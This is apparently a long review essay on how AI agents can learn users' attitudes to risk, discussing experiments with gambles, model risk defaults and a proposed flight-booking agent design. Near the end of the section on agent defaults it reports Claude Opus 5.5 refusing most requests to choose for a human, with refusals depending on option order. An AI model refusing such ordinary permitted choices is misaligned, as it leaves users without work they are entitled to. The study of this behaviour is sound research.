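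Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to make models match the risk attitudes of 400 fictional people, or personas. A language model wrote the personas, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market. A language model then labelled each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The researchers used DPO to train the models to prefer statements that fitted the persona's label, such as that risky bets feel thrilling, over statements that didn't. Gambles appeared only in the test, where the models played new personas and chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts.

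Without real users, nobody could check whether the labels were right. When Liu and colleagues tried this labelling method on a Llama model, the model labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with research showing that women are more risk-averse on average. But an average difference wouldn't by itself justify labels this lopsided, and an agent that relied on them would treat many users as stereotypes.

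Training mostly moved the models' choices in the intended direction, but the results were not always sensible. For personas meant to avoid risk with both gains and losses, the Llama model's estimated loss aversion (λ) rose from 0.32 to 0.55. That is still below 1, so its choices implied that a $10 loss mattered less to these cautious people than a $10 gain. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for real people was 2.25. Feedback from cautious users could have alerted the researchers to the problem.

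### Testing on more gambles

Developers usually test a preference model on comparisons they kept out of its training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised the training questions, but it can't reveal an error that affects the test questions too.

Suppose a traveller says in a questionnaire that they would risk a tight connection to save at least two hours on average, but with real flights they would do so only to save at least three. A model trained on some of the traveller's answers learns the two-hour threshold and predicts the rest perfectly. An agent using this model then books the risky flight whenever it saves between two and three hours, and the traveller is unhappy each time.

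A model that predicts human choices can also score well by learning people's mistakes. In some of the pairs in Peterson and colleagues' data, one gamble was worse than the other in every respect. Some people chose it anyway, so the blended model includes a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble. That makes its predictions more accurate, but a traveller wouldn't want an agent to pick the worse flight at the same rate.

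A model could score well and still be far from a useful agent. Bagaïni and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between choice tasks and the reported frequency of risky acts. At that correlation, even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's choice-task scores could tell which of two people took risks more often only about 51% of the time. It would probably do better with behaviour that closely resembled the questions, but developers couldn't tell how much better from its score on gambles.

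Using real people's answers doesn't solve this problem if the test still consists of gambles, as it did in Ellis and Huang's study. The developer also needs to test the model on some real decisions. In the flight example, a handful of bookings where the risky flight saved between two and three hours could reveal an error that wouldn't show up in ten thousand more imaginary pairs.

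## How well can an AI agent act for a user on the strength of such choices?

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, which used gambles for small sums, an AI agent that had seen a person choose one gamble from each of 13 pairs predicted about three quarters of that person's choices in 13 similar pairs. An agent that had read only a short written instruction from the same person did almost as well.

### How the experiment worked

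Ellis and Huang recruited US adults online between February and April 2026. For each gamble, participants could see the expected value, the variance, the best and worst outcomes and the chance of the best one. After choosing a gamble from each of the first 13 pairs, they wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the instruction and could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

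The analysis covers 267 people. It leaves out six whose instructions contained no useful information and 23 who had pasted in text, which another AI system might have written.

For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's first 13 choices, and the other the written instruction. For comparison, they also fitted the standard expected utility model to the same 13 choices, with one number for risk aversion (γ) and one for precision (η). The table shows how often each method predicted the person's new choices.

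| Method | Easy pairs (2) | Behavioural pairs (6) | Hard pairs (5) | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with past choices | 99% | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| Agent with written instruction | 95% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Expected utility model | 99% | 72% | 70% | 75% |

Random guessing would match 6.5 of the 13 choices on average. The agent given an instruction matched about 9.2, and the agent given past choices matched about 9.6.

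The language model did no better than the expected utility model, which needs only two numbers per person. A developer whose agent will choose between gambles with stated probabilities could therefore use the expected utility model, where γ also measures the user's estimated caution. About 70% of participants had an estimated γ between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.34 in that group. For someone with that median value, a coin flip between $100 and $25 is worth about $58. A language model is more useful when someone first has to turn a page of flight options into outcomes and probabilities, but the experiment didn't test that.

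### Easy, behavioural and hard pairs

In the easy pairs, one gamble was better in every respect or had a much higher expected value. One such pair was a choice between a gamble with equal chances of $15 and $11.50 and a gamble with a 25% chance of $15.50 and a 75% chance of $2.50. Almost everyone makes the same choice in these pairs, so they raise every method's score without showing that the method has learned anything about the user. On the other 11 pairs, the agent given past choices matched about 70% of the user's choices, and the agent given an instruction matched about 66%.

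The behavioural pairs were designed to reveal contradictions such as the common ratio effect, in which people's choices shift when the odds are scaled down. The agent with past choices was four percentage points better on these. The hard pairs had closer expected values or more outcomes, and no simple rule settled them. For example, one offered a choice between an even chance of $5 or nothing and a gamble that paid $3, $2.75 or $1. The two-point difference on these pairs could be due to chance.

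These percentages count every mismatch equally, although some cost far more than others. Taking the wrong gamble in the easy pair above loses $7.50 of expected value, while the most anyone could lose in a behavioural pair was 79 cents. The agent with an instruction got 5% of the easy choices wrong, compared with 1% for the agent with past choices. That difference may matter more to a user than the similar difference on behavioural pairs.

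### Why the instructions fell short

Words can carry most of the useful information about a person's attitude to risk, but people left some of it out of their instructions. To test whether the instructions failed because words can't describe this attitude well enough, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's first 13 choices and the same writing task that the person had received. A new agent that saw only Claude's description matched 73% of the person's later choices, almost as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves.

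People's instructions were also much shorter than Claude's, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546. People more often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude more often used "expected" and "value". When the agent used people's instructions to predict the choices they had just made, it got only 70% right, compared with 80% when it used Claude's descriptions. Claude wrote these long descriptions with all the answers in view, so the remaining errors suggest that many people's choices don't follow a rule that is easy to write down.

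Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty in expressing their preferences. Lack of effort could also explain much of it. Someone who wants to finish an online study may write two vague sentences even if they could explain themselves well. A traveller about to spend $2,000 might take more care.

The two agents' scores were also closer when a person's instruction resembled Claude's description. The researchers say that the gap essentially disappears as the two texts become more alike, but the evidence for this is weak. Similarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the gap, and even for identical texts, the fitted line predicts a gap of about seven points for a typical person.

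### People who contradict themselves

Each person's first set of answers could contain up to four contradictions of the common ratio or common consequence kind, in either direction. A quarter of participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Both agents were less accurate for people with more contradictions. In Ellis and Huang's fitted estimates, the agent with past choices matches 78% of the choices of someone with no contradictions, and the agent with an instruction matches 77%. For someone with all four, the figures fall to 67% and 61%.

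A high count may just reflect noise, since someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would show two of the four contradictions on average. But if all the contradictions were noise, past choices would predict them no better than an instruction would. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, past choices outperformed an instruction by about ten points for people with all four contradictions. Some of the contradictions therefore seem regular enough for an agent to learn.

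### How much better could an agent do?

No agent can match every choice a person makes if the person would answer differently on another day. Four of the five hard pairs in the first set came from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), an experiment in which 80 students saw each pair three times, with other questions in between. On these pairs, 39% to 51% of the students changed their answer at least once, compared with 3% or fewer on most of the easy pairs.

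These figures provide a useful benchmark. Suppose a student answers A, A and B. Only one of the three possible comparisons between those answers is a match. If a share s of students change their answer, the average rate of agreement between two answers to the same question is

1 − (2/3)s

This gives 74% for the most consistent hard pair, 66% for the least consistent, and about 70% on average. The agent with past choices matched 69% of Ellis and Huang's hard choices, about as well as a person's own previous answer to the same question would.

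A perfect predictor could do better than that by always naming the option the person chooses more often. How much better depends on how the inconsistency is spread across students. On average, 46% of students changed their answer on a hard pair. If all students were equally inconsistent, each would choose their favourite 81% of the time, so a perfect predictor would score 81%. If instead 39% never changed and the other 61% chose at random, three quarters of the second group would change their answer at least once in three tries, which again gives 46%. A perfect predictor would then be right every time for the first group and half the time for the second, and would score about 70%.

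If repeated answers are independent, the limit on hard pairs is therefore between 70% and 81%. At 81%, the best agent could still gain 12 points, four times the overall difference between past choices and instructions, but at 70% it could gain almost nothing. The calculation is rough because the students didn't see the expected values that Ellis and Huang displayed, and seeing them might have made the students more consistent. The pairs used to score the agents were also altered versions.

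Some of the inconsistency was deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva also told students in advance that they would ask questions three times in a row, and 71% still changed at least one answer. Most of those who explained why said they did it on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify.

### Users misjudge which agent is better

Before choosing from the second set of pairs, participants decided which agent should act for them, and 61% selected the one with their past choices. About 64% of participants selected an agent that did at least as well as the other. The share was 71% among those who selected the agent with their past choices but only 53% among those who selected the one with their instruction, so nearly half of that group would have done better with the other agent.

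Most people were trying to pick the better agent. They later estimated how many choices each agent would predict correctly, earning 25 cents for each correct guess, and 82% had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. People who relied on their own instructions expected them to work better than their past choices, but on average the instructions worked worse. Their instructions were also less accurate than those of people who chose the other agent. When explaining their choice of agent, 76% of participants mentioned the AI's ability, but only 49% mentioned their own ability to communicate.

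A developer can judge an instruction better by testing it on choices the user has already made than by asking the user who wrote it. Instructions that matched more of a person's earlier choices also tended to match more of the later ones, with a correlation of 0.43. The developer could therefore warn the user if an instruction does badly on a few past choices.

The effect of giving one agent both kinds of information depends on the model. The two original agents disagreed on 26% of the new choices. With only two options, exactly one agent is right whenever they disagree, so the three-point overall lead of the agent with past choices means it was right in about five disagreements out of nine. A Claude agent with both kinds of information sided with the instruction in 66% of these cases, so it did significantly worse than the agent with past choices alone. A GPT-5.4 agent sided with the past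 choices more often and did no worse. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training gives more weight to a user's stated goals, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause.

### More gambles, not flights

The design gave the agent with past choices an advantage that it might not have with real purchases. Most of the new easy and hard pairs were small variations on the old ones, and two were old pairs with prizes ten times as large, so an agent could often do well by finding the most similar earlier question and repeating the answer. A traveller's answers about gambles include no question that similar to a choice between a long and a short layover.

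Participants had very little money at stake in each choice. A computer picked one of four sets of 13 decisions, three made by agents and one by the participant, and then played one gamble from that set. Each choice a participant made from a new pair therefore had a 1 in 52 chance of determining the payment. When the expected values in a pair differed by 36 cents, choosing the lower one cost less than a cent on average.

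The experiment also compared choices with free text, but it did not test an agent given the user's answer to a standard self-report question, such as "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" In Bokern and colleagues' Dutch data, such ratings predicted share ownership and self-employment better than choices between gambles did. A rating might still predict further choices between gambles less well than past choices do, because it has no units.

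### What an agent does by default

An agent that knows nothing about its user must still choose by some default, and it may fall back on the same default when an instruction is vague. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this default in nine language models. In one test, each model chose between sure amounts of tokens and a coin flip worth 10 tokens on average, with no stated value for the tokens. The sure amounts rose in steps of one token, so a model that chose the flip over a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral.

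| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that most recent models are close to risk-neutral and that Claude Opus 5 is the exception. That fairly summarizes their tests as a whole, but the last column, which covers choices made for a person, matters most for an agent with a user. In those choices, Kimi K3 was slightly more cautious than Opus 5, and GLM-5.2 was almost as cautious.

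A risk-neutral default takes more risk than many users would like. Someone with a γ of 0.34, the median among Ellis and Huang's moderately cautious participants, would accept about 7 tokens in place of a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-5.6 valued that flip at about 9.5 tokens, so when acting for this user it would turn down offers of 8 or 9 tokens that the user would have accepted.

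Older models erred in the other direction. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini demographic details about people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to predict those people's choices between gambles. Both predicted more caution than the people showed. Mikaelson and colleagues found that, among OpenAI's full-sized models, the value placed on the 20-token flip rose from 7.6 with GPT-4.1 to 9.3 with GPT-5.1 and 9.5 with GPT-5.6. A developer who told an agent to be a little bolder to correct for GPT-4's caution would now be making the mismatch worse.

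The default also changes with the stakes. In coin flips with an average prize of $10, GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the risk. Sonnet 5 would accept 10% less at the lower stakes and 24% less at the higher, so it would take about $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, but a model's caution may not rise at the same rate as its user's. Testing an agent only on small purchases may therefore not show a developer how it would handle a pension.

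Realistic descriptions affected some models much more than others. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions chose between a fund with a guaranteed return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious in this scenario but close to neutral in the other 12. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13. In the pension scenario, it calculated that the risky fund had the higher average return, then argued that a shortfall would hurt retirees who had no time to recover. It based this argument on the scenario and not on anything the retirees had said about risk, though a good human adviser might say the same.

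Newer models are less likely to reason this way. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The written reasoning may not show how a model decided. Still, an AI travel agent built on such a model might treat a missed wedding as a few extra hours of travel unless the user or developer told it otherwise.

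Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested for sensitivity to irrelevant details. They describe it as "substantially more stable" than the others, but their figures measure spread, so larger numbers mean less stability. Across repeated answers to the same question, the standard deviation of its estimated certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the other three. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its estimate by about 1.5 tokens, more than the difference between choosing for itself and for a person. The same change had no effect on the other three models. Their stability probably comes from calculating the expected value each time, so it isn't evidence that they would represent a cautious user well.

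All of these tests used even odds, so they don't show how a model would treat a 5% chance of missing a flight. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 often wouldn't choose. It refused 69% of requests to choose for a human when the tokens had no stated value, and up to a third of requests in some tests that contained only numbers. Refusals also sometimes depended heavily on the order of the options. In a scenario about how much freedom an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

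## How can the questions be improved or replaced?

A developer can improve questions about gambles or replace them. Researchers usually judge an improved question by whether it makes answers more consistent. Consistency is not enough for an agent's users, because consistent answers about gambles can still be a poor guide to the flights those users would choose.

### Shorter lists and fewer outcomes

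*Holt-Laury as a gumball machine* (Vasco and Vázquez-De Francisco, 2025) tested Alfonso and colleagues' shorter, visual version of the ten-row price list. People choose between two gumball machines on each of six screens. Each machine holds five balls, and each ball is a prize. In the third pair, one machine has two balls worth 10 and three worth 8, while the other has two worth 20 and three worth 2. About 80% of 4,787 Spanish adolescents answered consistently. In Alfonso and colleagues' earlier study, only 35% of 715 adolescents did so on an eleven-choice version of Holt and Laury's list.

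The shorter length explains only part of the improvement. If every answer is equally likely to be a mistake, and one mistake makes a person inconsistent, a consistency rate of 35% over eleven choices corresponds to 56% over six. The rest of the improvement may come from the pictures or from differences between the two groups. The short list is also less precise. Picking the safer machine three times puts γ, the degree of risk aversion, between 0.09 and 0.77, while switching after row 6 of the original list puts it between 0.41 and 0.68.

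People also seem to choose differently when gambles have fewer outcomes. In *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, Arrieta and Nielsen (2024) had people choose between gambles with two, three or ten outcomes, then describe their method to someone who tried to guess their choices. The descriptions raised the share of correct guesses by 2 percentage points for two outcomes, 5 for three and 12 for ten. Arrieta and Nielsen infer that people turn to easily described rules as gambles become more complex. People who used such rules also answered repeated questions more consistently, so consistent answers about ten-outcome gambles may come from a shortcut. Two-outcome questions reduce that risk, though the experiment didn't test whether they predict everyday choices better.

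### Checks, repeats and balanced amounts

The last row of Holt and Laury's list works as a comprehension check, because the riskier option is certain to pay more. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* excluded from its analysis the 16 of 100 people who failed this check. An agent can't exclude its user, but it can explain the question again or switch to a simpler one. The gumball task starts with a similar check, a choice between a certain 8 and a certain 2, so a developer can notice confusion before collecting the other answers.

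Screening out inattentive respondents doesn't make up for a badly designed question. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, asked people to name a selling price for a card with a fixed cash value, so naming any price other than that value was a mistake. They excluded people who rushed through the instructions or failed both attention questions. The rest still made bigger mistakes when the range of possible prices was wider, whether or not the money was real.

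Repeating questions gives a developer a rough estimate of choice noise, which can look like a dislike or love of risk, as *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* also shows. But a few repeats reveal little about one user. If a user picks their favourite of two options 90% of the time, their two answers to a repeated question agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. When five questions are each asked twice, this user has a 63% chance of contradicting themselves at least once. A much noisier user, who picks their favourite 75% of the time, has a 10% chance of showing no contradictions. The developer should therefore start from the noise typical of other users and adjust it slightly using the repeats.

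Placing the sure amounts evenly above and below the gamble's expected value has better support. Only 16% of the results that Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues reviewed came from balanced questions. Under their fitted model, the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion would be about −0.02 if half the questions favoured each option. For a 50% chance of $300, a developer could offer sure amounts from $10 to $290 in steps of $20. Someone answering at random would then look risk-neutral instead of cautious. But careless answers would still pull a cautious user's estimate towards the middle of the list.

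### Sliders and halving

The slider that Clatterbuck and colleagues mention would spare users from filling in a long list, but they don't report evidence that it makes the answers more accurate. The slider's range may influence answers more than its starting position does, given what Drichoutis and colleagues found about ranges of prices. In *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024) had people divide money between a stock and a deposit using a slider that started in the middle. In a further study they removed the starting position, and people still put about half their money in the stock.

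A developer can also halve the range with each question. In *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, which used options with unclear odds, the first sure amount was $50. The next was $25 for people who took the $50 and $75 for people who refused it. Four such answers narrow a $100 range to about $6, and a list would need 15 rows to be as precise. However, later questions can't correct an early mistake. If a user with a certainty equivalent of $45 mistakenly refuses the $50, every later sure amount will be above $50. Repeating the first question at the end would often catch the mistake.

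### Letting users experience the odds

Users may understand a risk better after seeing simulated outcomes. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, gave 105 students in Zurich a full description of five investment products and had them choose one. The students then drew 130 simulated returns and chose again. About 51% changed their choice, with 35% moving to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one. On average, they didn't regret taking more risk.

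Lejarraga and colleagues found no such shift in four online studies with 3,804 participants. In the first study, people who used a simulator put 53% of their money in the stock, compared with 51% of those who read a description and 52% of those who had neither. The Zurich students had to draw all 130 returns and then invested once, whereas the online participants could stop drawing after a short minimum and then invested over 20 rounds. Simulation may therefore work only if people draw more returns than most users have the patience for.

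A simulation can also hide rare events. According to *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they experience them. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* also warns that personal experience of rare risks can mislead. If a connection fails 2% of the time, 67% of users who watch 20 simulated trips will see no failures, compared with 7% of those who watch 130. In the second study by Lejarraga and colleagues, the stock had a 2% chance of a large loss in each round. People who read a description invested 47% of their money in it, while those who used the simulator invested 56%. For missed flights, a developer should at least state the odds alongside any simulation.

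### Three principles for better questions

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers who still want to ask about choices should ask within the domain where the agent will act, accept coarse answers, and make the questions resemble real decisions. They acknowledge that they can't fully evaluate such methods without reliability data.

The first principle has support beyond the surveys of self-ratings. *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* describes several experiments in which people's attitudes differed between kinds of reward, such as money and health, though every experiment included at least one hypothetical reward.

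Ellis and Huang provide encouraging evidence that an agent can learn a person's preferences from a few choices. An agent that knew nothing about a person matched 65% of their later choices between gambles. With two of the person's earlier choices it matched 71%, the same as an agent with a written instruction, and with all 13 it matched 74%. The two choices had to come from informative questions, since with two easy questions the agent matched only 68%.

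The third principle is plausible, but a fully realistic question would bring back the problem that real flights differ in many ways besides risk. A sensible compromise is to show realistic itineraries that differ only in travel time and the chance of a missed connection.

### From a rating to a matching agent

Clatterbuck and colleagues would rather start by asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 than by asking choice questions. They would then sort users into five classes and give each class an agent with a matching attitude to risk. Their example is deciding how early to arrive for an international flight.

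| Rating | Class | Arrival before departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer also labels the actions available to the agent, from extremely safe to extremely risky. Experts could assign the labels, or the developer could rank actions using data, for example by how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are.

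The agent can then adjust to the user within one domain. If someone who answered 3 keeps choosing slightly tighter connections, the agent takes slightly more risk with travel but leaves the person's class unchanged. It can also ask whether a layover was too long, too short or about right. If the person's behaviour differs greatly from their rating, the agent may move them to another class. Clatterbuck and colleagues would not let an agent apply what it learns in one domain to another, because people's attitudes to risk differ between domains.

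### Would the five classes work?

Clatterbuck and colleagues haven't tested the scheme on users and call for more research. They also point out that some people might be happier with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own.

Self-ratings are more repeatable than choices between gambles, but sorting them into classes exaggerates small changes. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and people's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.6, about the average for such questions. Only about 44% of people would land in the same class both times, and about one in ten would move by two classes or more. An AI system using these classes could tell a traveller to arrive four hours early in March and three hours early in April, even though the traveller's preferences hadn't changed.

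The same problem arises in financial advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) audited seven language models using real people's repeated answers to a question about risk tolerance. It cites earlier research in which a language model's advice responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. Any adviser, human or AI, that relies so heavily on one answer will recommend different portfolios to the same person when noise changes that answer.

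The arrival times in the table are a matter of judgement, and they probably make the classes too different. Suppose travellers' usual arrival times have a standard deviation of 45 minutes and a correlation of 0.2 with their ratings. That correlation is generous, because self-ratings tend to match reports of specific behaviour only weakly. Someone who answers 7 or 8 would then arrive on average only about 19 minutes later than someone who answers 2 or 3, whereas the table puts them two hours apart. A developer could correct the times by asking a few hundred travellers for both their rating and their usual arrival time.

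A general question also misses differences between domains, but this is easily fixed by asking about willingness to take risks when travelling. It is harder to account for capacity for risk, which a rating of willingness leaves out altogether. *One Size Fits None* (2026) explains that financial advisers have to assess both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to do so, which includes their savings and the time until they need the money. Language models in that study focused almost entirely on willingness. Two travellers who are equally willing to take risks need different flights if only one of them can afford a second ticket.

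### Building the five agents

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that users could pick a model whose measured attitude to risk suits them. But the nine models in the paper's main test wouldn't give users a clearly bold option. When choosing for a human, all nine valued a coin flip worth 10 tokens on average at between 7.8 and 9.6 tokens.

Prompts can widen the range of answers, though not precisely. Wang and colleagues gave small open models a 13-question investor questionnaire that sorts people into five levels of risk tolerance. A cautious prompt moved one Qwen model from the average level to the lowest, but a mathematical version of the model stayed at average. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) also found that GPT, Gemini and Llama adjusted by different amounts to the investor they were asked to represent. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that prompts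 activate unrelated concepts and do not easily produce gradual changes. Adjusting risk-related features inside the model produced smoother changes in its choice between shares and government bonds.

Prompting a model to be cautious can even cause errors in decisions where caution is irrelevant. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) told models that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, then had them bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid what the item is worth, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. The prompt increased the average underbid from 2.67 to 4.71.

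A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the user's risk attitude out of the prompt. The language model would extract times and probabilities from the flight options, and a short formula would choose a flight.

### Watching what users do

Observed behaviour seems the natural replacement for questions, since an agent that has seen a traveller choose flights doesn't have to infer anything from gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider such data highly valid for this reason. They want the data to cover varied circumstances, include the options the user rejected, and not be limited to decisions that turned out well, but few travellers' booking histories would meet all these conditions.

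Bookings also reflect prices and circumstances, such as whether an employer would pay for a missed flight. And once an agent starts booking, the booking history consists largely of its own decisions. If it wrongly concludes that a traveller is cautious and then books only long layovers, that record will seem to confirm its mistake. The agent should therefore learn only from choices the traveller makes, and occasionally include a riskier flight among the options it shows.

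Asking people to describe their past behaviour is quicker. An agent could ask how early they usually get to the airport or how often they miss flights. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people remember surprising and negative events more easily, forget which alternatives they had, and may describe themselves too favourably.

### Asking during the conversation

Follow-up questions let an agent ask about risk when a real decision depends on it. *One Size Fits None* leaves open whether advice improves when a model gathers information over several turns, so the main argument for asking this way is that it resembles real choices.

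A question's wording can influence the answer. For example, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking users whether they would like a longer layover, but their question begins "Given your preference for lower risk." This phrase reminds users of their earlier answer and encourages them to repeat it. A neutral question would state the facts: "This connection saves three hours on average but has a 10% chance of failing. Do you want it?"

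Feedback after a trip has a different problem, which is that it depends on luck. A traveller who sat through a four-hour layover when every flight was on time will probably say it was too long, but might have been grateful for it if the first flight had been three hours late. The agent should ask travellers whether they would make the same choice again given the odds they faced at the time, although some will still judge by the result.

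### A design for one flight agent

A flight agent could combine a rating, a few realistic choices and corrections from use. Suppose it has to estimate how many hours a tight connection must save on average, after allowing for missed connections, before the traveller will accept it. The figures below are invented. A developer would estimate real ones from travellers who had answered the same questions and then booked flights.

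The agent first asks how willing the traveller is to take risks when travelling, and the traveller answers 7. Other people who gave this answer typically accept a tight connection if it saves at least 1 hour, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The agent then shows four pairs of itineraries that differ only in travel time and risk, and repeats one pair to check for noise. These answers suggest that this traveller's threshold is 3 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 hour.

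If the errors in the two sources are independent, the agent should weight each by the inverse of its squared standard deviation:

(1/2² × 1 + 1/1² × 3) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 2.6 hours

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.9 hours. The two estimates differ by 2 hours, which is normal for measures this noisy (√(2² + 1²) = 2.2 hours), so the agent has no reason to question the traveller. If the estimate from the choices had been 7 hours, the gap would have been nearly three times the normal size, and an average might have matched neither the rating nor the choices. The agent should then ask what the traveller had in mind. They may have been thinking of skiing when they gave the rating, or of a particular trip when they chose the itineraries.

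The agent also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain estimate. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that treating someone as more cautious than they are may be a lesser wrong than treating them as bolder than they are. Suppose needless caution counts as a harm of 1, an unwanted risk as 3, and interrupting the traveller to ask as 0.2. If p is the probability that the traveller would want the tight connection, the expected harm is p for booking the safe flight, 3(1 − p) for booking the tight connection, and 0.2 for asking. The agent picks the option with the lowest expected harm.

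| Average time saved by the tight connection | Probability that the traveller wants it | What the agent does | If it can't reach the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | Books the safe flight | Same |
| 3 hours | 67% | Asks | Books the safe flight |
| 3.5 hours | 84% | Asks | Books the tight connection |
| 4 hours | 94% | Books the tight connection | Same |

The same rule provides a default for someone who has answered no questions. If travellers' thresholds average 2 hours with a standard deviation of 2.5, the agent would book a tight connection without asking only if it saved nearly 6 hours. The rating and the four pairs lower that to about 4 hours for this traveller, so the agent interrupts them somewhat less often.

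An instruction about a particular trip should change how serious the agent considers a mistake on that trip, not its estimate of the traveller's general preferences. If the traveller mentions a wedding, the agent should treat a missed connection as much worse for that trip and ask even about the 4-hour saving, without concluding that the traveller has become more cautious about flying in general. The developer should write this rule down instead of leaving it to the language model, since Claude and GPT-5.4 gave instructions different weight in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

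Suppose the agent asks about a tight connection that saves 3 hours, and the traveller declines it. If the agent allows for a 10% chance that the answer was a slip, its estimate of the threshold rises from 2.6 to about 3.3 hours. The probability that the traveller would want a connection that saves 4 hours falls from 94% to about 85%, so next time the agent asks before booking one.

If the traveller's bookings from before they used the agent show only tight connections, the agent should ask whether price or an employer's policy explains them. If neither does, the bookings should count for more than the answers about imaginary itineraries, because they are the kind of decision the agent has to make. Until the traveller replies, the agent keeps its current estimate and follows the table. What it learns applies only to flights, so an agent that invests the same person's savings should start with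 its own question about money.
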